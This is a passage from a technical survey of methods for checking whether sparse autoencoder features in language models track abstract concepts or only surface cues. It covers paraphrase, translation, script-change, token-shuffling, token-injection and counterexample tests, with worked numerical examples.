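Researchers have done something similar with images. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019) generated sets of images that differ from each other as much as possible while a neuron's activation stays within a chosen range. For a volcano neuron, the images included lava flowing into water and clouds of ash. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) moved images away from a reference image while trying to preserve a unit's activation. The activation fell by 34 per cent on average.

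The same idea can be adapted to text and a known category. This version is an illustration:

$$\min_t\; s(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(t) \ge \tau \;\text{ and }\; H(t) \le h$$

Here $s(t)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the category, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable activation and $h$ is the highest acceptable cross-entropy. Suppose that a feature's top-activating examples are Python errors with activations of about 12. A researcher sets $\tau = 6$ and $h = 5$, and the search considers five texts with these invented values:

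| Text | $s$ | $f$ | $H$ | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python error message | 0.98 | 12.0 | 3.1 | Yes |
| JavaScript with a wrong formula | 0.40 | 9.1 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Bread recipe with a cup of salt | 0.03 | 7.2 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Bread recipe with a teaspoon of salt | 0.02 | 0 | 3.3 | No, inactive |
| Jumble of word fragments and brackets | 0.01 | 14.0 | 9.2 | No, not fluent |

The constrained search picks the salty recipe, which has the lowest $s$ of the three texts that meet both limits. EPO would never pick the recipe, because it activates the feature less than the Python error message does and is also less fluent, so it isn't on EPO's frontier. The jumble has the highest EPO score when $\lambda$ is below about 0.33, and the error message has the highest score above that.

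The threshold $\tau$ needs to be fairly high. The objective gives no extra reward for activation beyond $\tau$, so the search will tend to find texts that barely exceed it. For the "example" neuron, activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases related to examples, but many other strings produced activations up to 5. A threshold of 3 would have made the neuron look much broader than it is.

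The measure of distance also affects what the search finds. When Tausani and colleagues measured distance in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle or late layer of the network, texture and pose changed instead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, did not settle how different two inputs should be or which measure to use. For text, a measure based on shared words would reward paraphrases, while a classifier for Python errors rewards a change of subject. The classifier can also make mistakes, so a person should check that the text the search selects is outside the category.

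Turning a Python error into a recipe one token at a time would probably fail, because most of the texts in between would be nonsense. It should be easier to start from recipes, letters and match reports, which already have a low $s$, and edit them until the activation reaches $\tau$. A failed search would be only weak evidence that the feature is narrow, since these procedures often miss suitable inputs that exist.

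A successful search would not prove that the feature is abstract either. A feature for the word "Error" could lead the search to the correct "Trial and Error Bread" recipe, so the result still needs to be checked with controlled comparisons.

### When an optimised string says little about ordinary text

An optimised string can activate a feature in ways that ordinary text does not, for example through interference from unrelated concepts. If a string combines five such concepts, each with a strength of 20 and an overlap of 0.05 with the feature's encoder weights, together they add 5 to the feature's total. Ordinary text would rarely contain the right combination, but optimisation favours anything that raises the activation.

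In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) optimised images for each class and compared the activity these produced in an image model with the activity produced by natural images of the same class. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the two patterns of activity were about as dissimilar as those produced by natural images of different classes. They also found that 0.69 per cent of the channels (groups of units) in another model, ResNet-50, were inactive on every image in its training set. The optimised images for these channels looked much like those for any other channel, so a convincing visualisation doesn't show that ordinary inputs ever activate a unit.

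A fluency limit excludes the most obvious nonsense, but ContextBench's upper limit of 9 is lenient. It is almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured for ordinary text, although they used a different model and shorter texts. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency (rank correlation 0.94), but the 80 rated texts came from a story-editing task, not from a search for inputs that activate features.

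Fluency also doesn't guarantee that a string is informative. Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to a simple gradient search lowered activations and didn't make the strings noticeably easier to interpret. Without the penalty, strings with higher activations tended to be more interpretable (correlation 0.645). This is a good reason not to discard every odd string, but the result mostly concerns whether strings show a pattern researchers already know. The fluency limit still matters for claims about ordinary text.

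A theme that appears in many runs from unrelated starting texts is much better evidence of a stable pattern than one very high activation. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. Cardoso and colleagues also found that gradient searches from the same starting string often ended at quite different activations. Many runs can still produce the same spurious theme if the interference behind it is easy to reach from any starting text.

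The most useful check is to rewrite the optimised input as natural text and test it again. Suppose several searches on a feature labelled "Python errors" return broken strings containing "loaf", "cup" and "salt". A researcher could write 20 ordinary recipes with a wrong quantity and 20 matching recipes with the right one, without reusing the strings' odd spelling or punctuation. If only the recipes with errors activate the feature strongly, it probably represents a broader concept than Python errors. If all 40 do, the feature may respond to recipes as well as Python errors. If none do, the original strings probably activated the feature through interference or an unusual combination of tokens, and they give little reason to change the label.

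## Keeping the meaning and changing the wording, language or script

A feature that tracks a concept should stay active when a text keeps the concept and everything else changes. Researchers can test this by paraphrasing or translating a text that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues did a small test of this kind with sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

Translation rules out English spelling as the cue, but a feature for the word "error" could still be active in both English and Russian, because a model may represent the word and its Russian equivalent in much the same way. The text also has to be reworded so that neither word appears. Paraphrases and translations can help separate a concept from a cue, but they can't show whether the concept extends beyond the original category, because a paraphrased Python error is still a Python error.

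### The same sentence in two alphabets

Karne built a controlled test from 300 sentences in a collection of professional translations, drawn from news, children's textbooks and travel guides. The languages were English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

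Each sentence had a paraphrase in all four forms and an unrelated sentence of similar length as a control, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the final token at each layer.

To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. This is the Jaccard overlap:

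$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. Suppose an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase each activate 22 features and share 12 of them. Together they activate 32 different features, so the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. If they shared only 5, the overlap would be 5/39, or about 0.13.

| Texts compared | What they share | Mean overlap |
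|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Language, wording and meaning | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Language, script and meaning | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Script and meaning | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Meaning only | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | None of these | 0.13 |

The 0.39 is an average over all layers. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which would mean about 16 shared features out of 22. Llama-3.1-8B generally had lower overlaps but followed a similar pattern.

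This is strong evidence that many of the active features depend on what a sentence is about. It is weaker evidence that they track its exact meaning, because the control sentences were unrelated. Two versions of a sentence about a ski race share a sport, a news style and probably a person, and features for any of these would raise the overlap. A stricter control would use a sentence about the same race with a different winner. The result also depends on using the final token. When Karne averaged over all tokens or took the maximum, the overlaps were no longer cleanly separated from those of the controls.

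### Miss rates for single features

Karne then tested whether individual features behaved as their labels described. For each sentence, the test used the features active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. A language model read the features' public labels and discarded the third that did not clearly describe content, such as those about spelling or formatting. The *miss rate* is the share of the remaining feature–sentence pairs in which the feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

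| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1 per cent of the Serbian sentences, averaged over both scripts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature at layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Miss rates for Serbian paraphrases were within about three percentage points of those for the originals, so the wording of the Serbian sentences probably didn't cause the misses.

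The four-to-one ratio is hard to interpret because of how Karne chose the features. If a third of all features worked only in English and Russian, a third only in English and Serbian, and a third only in Russian and Serbian, no language would be at a disadvantage. But if a researcher kept only the features that are active in both English and Russian, none of them would work in Serbian. Karne acknowledges this and treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

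The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither was used in the selection. The miss rate at layer 53 was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). This effect is much smaller than the fourfold difference, but more convincing. A feature that tracked only meaning would have the same miss rate in both scripts.

Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text that were most common in the model's training data. About 0.2 per cent of web pages are in Serbian, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in Russian and more than 40 per cent in English. Serbian websites seem to use the Latin script more often than Cyrillic. The smallest model in the study, Gemma-3-1B, had a miss rate of 53.8 per cent for Serbian at its deepest tested layer, but only 5.9 per cent for English paraphrases. A model that small may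 not understand much Serbian.

Recording only the final token adds another uncertainty. If the "Olympic athletes" feature was active on the Cyrillic word for "skier" but inactive by the end of the sentence, Karne would have counted a miss.

Karne also checked 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92 per cent of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58 per cent. For example, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In cases like this the label doesn't fit the English sentence either, so the Serbian miss is weak evidence about whether the feature tracks its labelled concept. Using the 58 per cent figure to correct the miss rates would require the same check on sentences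 where the features stayed active, which Karne did not run.

### Why the meaning can survive when a feature drops out

The high overlaps and the high miss rates are compatible. Suppose five features all respond to sport, and each is active on 80 per cent of sentences about it, independently of the others. Each feature misses a fifth of the sentences, but at least three of the five are active on 94 per cent of them, so the group is a much more reliable sign of sport than any single feature. The advantage is smaller if the features tend to miss the same sentences, as they might in a language the model handles poorly.

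The overlap doesn't show whether other features replaced the ones that dropped out. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two further measures for this. If $A_0$ is the set of features active on the original and $A_v$ the set active on the changed version, they are

$$\text{inactive fraction} = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_v|}{|A_0|}, \qquad \text{newly active fraction} = \frac{|A_v \setminus A_0|}{|A_v|}.$$

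In the earlier example, with 22 features on each side and 12 in common, the inactive and newly active fractions are both 10/22, or 45 per cent. If the paraphrase had activated only the 12 shared features, the inactive fraction would still be 45 per cent, but the newly active fraction would be zero. Only in the first case could newly active features have taken over from the inactive ones. The study found that responses to differently altered prompts could be nearly the same size even though different features produced them.

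In a TopK SAE, only the $K$ features with the highest scores are active, so a paraphrase can also make a feature inactive by raising another feature's score. For example, if $K$ is 3 and the top four scores are 9, 7, 5.0 and 4.9, the feature with a score of 5.0 is active. A paraphrase that raises the fourth score to 5.2 makes that feature inactive, even though its own score hasn't changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of displacement happens. They had GPT-4o paraphrase 150 texts twice each, reviewed the paraphrases by hand, and examined GPT-2 SAEs with 12,288 features and a $K$ of 128. They sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94.1 per cent of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent in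 the group farthest from it. A paraphrase test is therefore much more informative when the original text activates the feature strongly.

Rare features, active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, were the least stable. They stayed active on 58.5 per cent of paraphrases, while features active on at least half of inputs stayed active on 95.6 per cent. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on single tokens but applied it to the average of all the token vectors in a text.

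They also found that rare features became less stable as $K$ rose, from 64.5 per cent at a $K$ of 32 to 49.7 per cent at 128. Tian and colleagues found the opposite, but they had first excluded features that weren't reliably active on their own examples. That would remove many of the features near the cutoff, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Karne's SAEs give each feature a fixed threshold, so other features can't displace it in this way. At layer 31, only 11.6 per cent of active features were within 10 per cent of their thresholds, so barely active features probably explain some of the misses there, but not most.

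### Shuffling the words

A paraphrase rarely changes every word. Karne's prompt required Claude to keep names, numbers and technical terms, so a feature for the word "Olympic" could stay active on every English paraphrase. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) address this in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* by also shuffling the original tokens, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. They adapted the procedure from Ma and colleagues' work on reasoning text.

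For each text that activates a feature, they measure the activation on the original ($z_{\text{orig}}$), a paraphrase of similar length ($z_{\text{para}}$), the shuffled tokens ($z_{\text{shuffle}}$) and an unrelated prompt ($z_{\text{base}}$). *Retention* is the share of the activation that remains after a change, once the baseline is subtracted:

$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

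The feature's *paraphrase robustness score* is its median retention under paraphrase minus its median retention under shuffling:

$$S = \operatorname{median} R(z_{\text{para}}) - \operatorname{median} R(z_{\text{shuffle}})$$

The following invented activations show how the score works. The original is the recipe with a cup of salt, and the paraphrase has 250 millilitres instead. With only one text, each median is the activation itself.

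| Feature | Original | Paraphrase | Shuffled | Unrelated | $R$, paraphrase | $R$, shuffled | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantities | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The word "cup" | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Recipes | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without the shuffled text, the features for wrong quantities and for recipes would look the same, because both keep 75 per cent of their activation under paraphrase. Shuffling separates them because shuffled text containing "cup", "teaspoon", "salt" and "yeast" is still recognisably about baking but no longer specifies how much salt to use.

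The recipe feature's score of zero doesn't make it spurious. It might be active on recipes in every language, and a list of ingredients in any order is good evidence of a recipe. Lin and colleagues treat a negative score as falsifying the claim that a feature is abstract, which seems too strict for features that track a subject. A paraphrase that replaced "dough" and "flour" with less typical words could easily weaken a recipe feature more than shuffling would. The score is better suited to concepts that depend on how words fit together, such as mistakes or reasoning.

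The score can also be unstable when the original activation is close to the baseline. With an original activation of 2.5 and a baseline of 2, a paraphrase with an activation of 3 would have a retention of 2. Taking the median over many texts reduces the effect of these extreme scores, but it is better to start from texts that activate the feature strongly.

Lin and colleagues calculated the score for 96 features associated with reasoning in a DeepSeek model. The score had a correlation of 0.27 with *nonlocality*, which measures how widely the influences on a feature are spread over the preceding text. This correlation is too weak for either measure to replace the other.

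Some paraphrase tests are much easier to pass. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for features that track personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each trait. A language model paraphrased all the texts, and the chosen features still met the original selection thresholds. The feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the texts that expressed the trait and 20 of those that didn't. The feature for openness also passed, but it was active on 208 of the texts with the trait and 113 of those without it. Passing shows that the link with openness didn't depend entirely on the original wording, but the feature had so many misses and false positives that "openness" is a poor label for it.

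### Boiling water and 100 °C

Paraphrases keep nearly all of a text's meaning. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared texts that share only one aspect of their meaning. They matched 18 water-related words and phrases with temperatures, such as "boiling water" with 100 °C, and ran short texts about each through Gemma-2-2B. For every concept, they found the 20 SAE features whose average activation rose most compared with texts that didn't mention that concept.

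"Boiling water" and 100 °C had none of these features in common, and neither did "steam" and 105 °C. The mean overlap was 0.016 for matching pairs and 0.012 for mismatched ones. Two sets of 20 that share one feature have an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026, so matching pairs shared less than one feature on average. The shared features were general. For instance, ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with their temperatures.

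The model's own vectors did show a relationship between the two groups. Cowley and colleagues calculated the change in the vector from one concept to another, such as from icy to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C. They compared the pattern of similarities among the water changes with that among the temperature changes. The two patterns had a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the matches. But the matching changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the model seems to arrange the two groups similarly without a shared direction for "hotter".

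A low overlap here doesn't mean the SAE's features are spurious. "Boiling water" in a kitchen scene and a thermometer reading of 100 °C are not paraphrases, and a good feature for boiling water could be inactive on the reading. The temperature texts were also short, fixed sentences, in which features for numbers and units probably took many of the top 20 places. A weaker feature for heat could have been active on both kinds of text without reaching the top 20 for either. But the result shows a risk in choosing test texts by association. Before treating an inactive feature as a failure, a researcher needs to decide whether the claimed concept is in both texts.

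### What a failed paraphrase can mean

A feature may be inactive on a paraphrase because the paraphrase changed the meaning. In one example that Huang and colleagues used, a woman "says" what her brother's favourite colour was, and in the paraphrase she "reveals" it. A feature for disclosing secrets should respond differently to the two versions, while a feature for colours should not. Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning therefore depends partly on the concept being tested.

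Karne's validation figures show how often a language model makes larger changes. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected it if not. Each speaker judged 200 sentences, 100 of which both judged.

| | English | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes, of 300 | 288 | 272 | 212 |
| Corrected because the meaning was wrong | 11 | 10 | 74 |
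| Corrected only because it sounded unnatural | 1 | 18 | 14 |
| Same decision by both judges, of 100 | 100 | 89 | 77 |

About a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases had an error in meaning. Even a changed tense or a missing detail counted as an error, and half of the Serbian corrections changed no more than two or three words. But a small change, such as a lost "not", can remove the concept that a feature tracks.

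These faults got past an automatic filter, which used another model to measure how similar each paraphrase was to the original. The average similarity was almost the same for Serbian (0.919) and Russian (0.927), although the native speakers corrected Serbian paraphrases three times as often as Russian ones. A high similarity score is therefore a poor substitute for a native speaker's check when the researcher can't read the language. Karne's main Serbian miss rates come from the professional translations, not from these paraphrases.

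If a feature is strongly active on the original text but inactive on a paraphrase with the same meaning, another feature may be active instead. Karne suggests that this might be a more general feature, but did not examine which features replaced the missing ones. A researcher can look for a replacement by listing the features that are active on each failed paraphrase but not on its original. For example, a feature for wrong quantities might be active on recipes in cups but not in millilitres. If another feature is active on most of the metric recipes with a mistake, and inactive on the corrected versions, the SAE has probably divided the concept between the two features. The original feature is then narrower than its label, even though the model represents the mistake in both cases.

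If no such feature appears, the researcher can ask the model which of two metric recipes has the wrong amount of salt. If the model answers correctly, the best remaining explanation is that the original feature depends on the wording and the SAE has no single feature for the whole concept.

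## Keeping the telltale words and removing the concept

Paraphrasing shows whether a feature needs particular words, but not whether those words alone activate it. The opposite test keeps the words that usually accompany a concept and removes the concept, as in the correct "Trial and Error Bread" recipe.

This test is especially useful for reasoning, because models tend to reason in a recognisable style, using phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to". Ma and colleagues ran a large version of it on six open models. They selected features that distinguish reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. For features that didn't respond, they had a language model write counterexamples. No feature that reached this step passed. This is strong evidence that the usual way of selecting reasoning features mostly finds cues, but much weaker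 evidence that SAEs have no features for reasoning.

### Selecting features by contrast

Researchers often look for reasoning features by *contrastive selection*. They run two collections of text through a model, one with reasoning and one without, and pick the features whose activations differ most. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, for example, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared small models solving maths problems step by step with the same models under plain prompting.

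Ma and colleagues used two collections of reasoning text. One contains worked solutions to 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other contains written-out reasoning about general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and other writing. They cut each text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and recorded a feature's highest activation anywhere in it. They then calculated Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

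$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average activations, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much activations vary within the groups. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on ordinary text, and $s$ is 5, then $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

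For each model, layer and reasoning collection, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they distinguished the two kinds of text fairly well.

This procedure favours features that are active on most reasoning texts, which can exclude a good feature for one kind of reasoning. Suppose one feature is active only when a text backtracks, and another is active on a common phrase. Each has an activation of 10 when active and 0 otherwise, with these invented frequencies:

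| | Backtracking feature | Common-phrase feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on reasoning texts | 10% | 60% |
| Active on ordinary texts | 0% | 10% |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.75 |

AUC is the chance that a random reasoning text has a higher activation than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. Ma and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.6, so they would have excluded the backtracking feature, even though it never activates wrongly.

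The two groups of text also differ in much more than reasoning. The reasoning texts are full of first-person narration, while the Pile ranges from legal documents to computer code. The top features depend on the choice of reasoning text. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the maths problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Features for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists, although some of the difference could come from different kinds of reasoning.

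Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem when both groups contained reasoning. They trained an SAE on 1,000 solutions that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. A small set of features separated the groups cleanly, but not necessarily by the quality of the reasoning. The high-reward solutions were much longer, and 99 per cent of them put the final answer in a box, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward solutions. A classifier that used only length, the boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed had an AUC of 0.70. One that used the words of the solutions reached 0.83 without using the model's internals.

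Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. The study was small, and the 0.70 varied widely between subsets of the data. Still, the method takes little effort and can be used to check any contrast. If a simple word-based classifier can separate the two groups of text, the selected features may depend on the same words.

### Inserting the words that activate a feature

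Ma and colleagues' next step, *token injection*, tests whether a few words are enough to activate a candidate feature. For each feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation across all occurrences of each token. They ranked sequences of two and three tokens the same way. To reduce the influence of chance, they included only tokens that occurred at least five times, pairs that occurred at least three times and triples that occurred at least twice.

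They then inserted the highest-ranked tokens into ordinary texts. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start of a 64-token text. Other versions scattered the tokens through the text, replaced existing words with them, or inserted pairs or triples. Some also kept the words that usually come before a token. They tried eight versions in all and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect.

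They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$ again, comparing 500 ordinary texts with 500 texts containing insertions. If a feature averages 2 on the ordinary texts and 5 on the texts with insertions, and $s$ is 5, then $d$ is 0.6. The table gives their four classes and combines the results for all 1,400 candidates in the main experiments.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates |
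|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

The main experiments cover 14 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. Between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates fell into the first three classes, depending on the configuration. Ma and colleagues tested eight more configurations with other models or other ways of ranking features, and the range across all 22 was 43 to 96 per cent.

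Chance explains very little of this. With 500 texts in each group, the sampling error in $d$ is about 0.06, so $d$ would rarely reach 0.2 if the true effect were zero, even with eight attempts.

The effect varied a lot between models. In Gemma-3-4B, inserting tokens had an average effect above 1.4 for the candidates from the maths problems. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.28 for maths and 0.21 for general questions, and only three of 200 candidates were token-driven. Most candidates in the two Gemma 2 models were weakly token-driven or context-dependent, so the evidence that a few words explain the features is much stronger for Gemma 3.

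A response to inserted words also doesn't mean that the words account for all of a feature's activity. Ma and colleagues compared activations for the maths candidates in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. The average rose from 416.5 on ordinary text to 549.8 after insertion, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominated the average, and the words accounted for much less of a typical feature's activity than the average suggests. Of the Gemma 3 layers, this one had the weakest insertion effects, so the words may account for more in the others.

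The design also lacks a control that inserts three unrelated words. Without one, a feature that responds to any odd interruption would seem to respond to its own top tokens. In the Gemma-3-12B layer, putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70 per cent of features. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the words don't need their usual context. But models also have unusually large activations at the start of a text, so position could explain part of the effect.

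Even when a feature does respond to a cue, the response can be reasonable. A language model processes text from left to right, and after "First, I need to" a plan is likely to follow. A planning feature might activate there and become inactive once the text turns out to contain no plan. A test that records only the highest activation would count this feature as a failure. Measuring whether the activation lasts would be informative, because a planning feature should stay active through a real plan.

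### Writing counterexamples for the features that remain

Inserting three words can't test whether a feature responds to a longer pattern, such as a sentence structure or writing style. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the context-dependent features with *language-model-guided falsification*, randomly sampling 20 when a configuration had more.

They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens, some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and the activation on each token. Gemini proposed what the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of text:

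- Texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern. One of these counted as a *false positive* if its highest activation was more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- Paraphrases of the activating texts that were supposed to keep the reasoning. One of these counted as a *false negative* if its highest activation was less than a twentieth of that maximum.

For a feature with a maximum of 600, a false positive needs an activation above 300 and a false negative needs one below 30. Paraphrases that only weaken the activation therefore don't count as false negatives. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if Gemini had produced three valid texts of each kind. Gemini then reviewed all the evidence and decided whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

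None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. None of the 126 features from the other models and ranking methods passed either. Failures were usually easy to find among the 153 features covered by the published figures on speed. Of these, 75 per cent needed no more than two rounds, which means that at least three of the first ten texts of each kind were valid counterexamples.

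Two features of Gemma-3-4B show what the counterexamples look like:

| | Feature 4010 | Feature 1148 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning text | A plan for working out how many stamps Lily has left, with the words "I need to" | A plan to "break down" the problem of supporting software in several languages |
| False positive | "First, I need to wipe the table", followed by remarks about crumbs and paper towels | A notice that a software update has "categorized" a settings menu |
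| False negative | Lily had 6 stamps and lost 1, so subtraction leaves 5 | A plan to split the same software problem "into smaller bits" |
| Gemini's explanation | The phrase "First, I need to" | Formal words for organising and dividing things |

Feature 4010 had an activation of about 677 on both the reasoning and the remarks about household chores. It was inactive on the stamp calculation, which keeps the arithmetic but drops the phrase. The evidence for feature 1148 is even clearer because the feature was inactive on a paraphrase that still describes breaking a problem into parts. It was active on a text that uses the formal vocabulary but solves no problem. The label "problem decomposition" would therefore be wrong, even though it would fit the feature's top-activating examples well.

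### How far the conclusion reaches

Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. Feature 14872 is active on first-person plans for solving arithmetic problems. One of its false positives describes working out which car tyre is low and looking up the right pressure. Gemini counted this as text without reasoning, but it involves some planning and arguably some reasoning.

Some paraphrases also remove the concept along with the wording. One text that activates feature 1123 describes how its writer decided to answer a question about progress in AI by first considering the current state of research. A false negative on the same subject opens by stating that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This statement contains no planning, so a feature for planning an answer should be inactive on it.

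These problems matter more because Gemini proposed the pattern, wrote the texts and gave the verdict. The activations are measured objectively, but whether a text contains reasoning is a judgement. It would help if people labelled the texts without knowing the activations, as the native speakers did with Karne's paraphrases. Even with better labels, most of the published features would probably still be judged spurious. Feature 14872, for example, was also inactive on a calculation that divides 17 sweets between two children, which is clearly reasoning.

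Ma and colleagues' strict criteria would also exclude a good feature that represents a narrower skill, such as dividing a quantity equally. Three counterexamples show that a feature makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on ordinary text.

The short texts are another limitation. A backtracking step often depends on a plan from several paragraphs earlier, and 64 tokens may not include both the plan and the change to it. They can easily include "First, I need to", so short texts make phrase detectors easier to find than features that track an argument.

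The results are also consistent with features that mix cues with reasoning, and there is some evidence that such features exist. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features associated with step-by-step reasoning also sharply reduced mathematical notation and boxed answers, and concludes that the same features carry both reasoning and formatting. But suppressing an important feature could damage the output in general, so this evidence is only suggestive.

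Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a more favourable conclusion about features selected using reasoning vocabulary. They found the features only in models with reasoning abilities, and amplifying them slightly improved benchmark results. The first finding fits a cue explanation too, because a model trained to reason writes words such as "wait" much more often, which makes a feature that detects them more useful. Ma and colleagues tested an SAE from the same line of work on a DeepSeek reasoning model. Inserted tokens affected 77 per cent of its candidate features for maths and 59 per cent of those for general questions. They tested 40 features further, and none passed. Ma and colleagues selected their candidates differently, so this isn't a direct test of Galichin and colleagues' features, but it is a good reason to test those features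 with cues in ordinary text.

### Rewriting whole passages with and without the cue

In a follow-up study, *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and tested narrower kinds of reasoning. They looked for features that track five relations, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. Their example of backtracking without a cue is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue "wait" but no backtracking.

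DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each relation. The researchers used 400 to select one feature per relation and kept 100 for testing. The model then rewrote each test passage twice. The cue-free version kept the relation but removed the telltale words, while the cue-only version kept such words but described events without the relation. Before testing, the researchers set a cutoff for each feature that no more than 5 per cent of ordinary documents exceeded, so that they could not choose one to suit the results.

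The study compared ordinary SAEs with a new design called Mean-Chunk, which averages the model's vectors over a passage before encoding them. The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66 per cent of the cue-free passages, while the features from two token-by-token SAEs each detected fewer than 5 per cent. This supports Ma and colleagues' view that token-by-token SAEs tend to represent cues, but suggests that a single feature can track a kind of reasoning even when the cues are absent.

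However, the test was harder for the token-by-token SAEs. For each passage, the researchers identified the words that most activated those SAEs' features, removed them from the cue-free version and put them in the cue-only version. They did nothing equivalent for the Mean-Chunk features, which might depend on other patterns of wording that the rewrites left in place. The 66 per cent result is therefore stronger evidence about the Mean-Chunk feature than the gap between the SAEs is about which design is best. A fairer test would also remove the sentences that contribute most to the Mean-Chunk activation.

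Wang and colleagues also combined the two tests into one score by averaging the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A feature that is never active would score 50 per cent, because it rejects everything and detects nothing. Averaged over all five relations, one token-by-token SAE scored 46.6 per cent and the other 25.9 per cent. A third design, Joint-Chunk, also uses averaged vectors but learns to predict the neighbouring passage as well. Its versions scored between 59 and 64 per cent, only modestly better than a feature that is never active.

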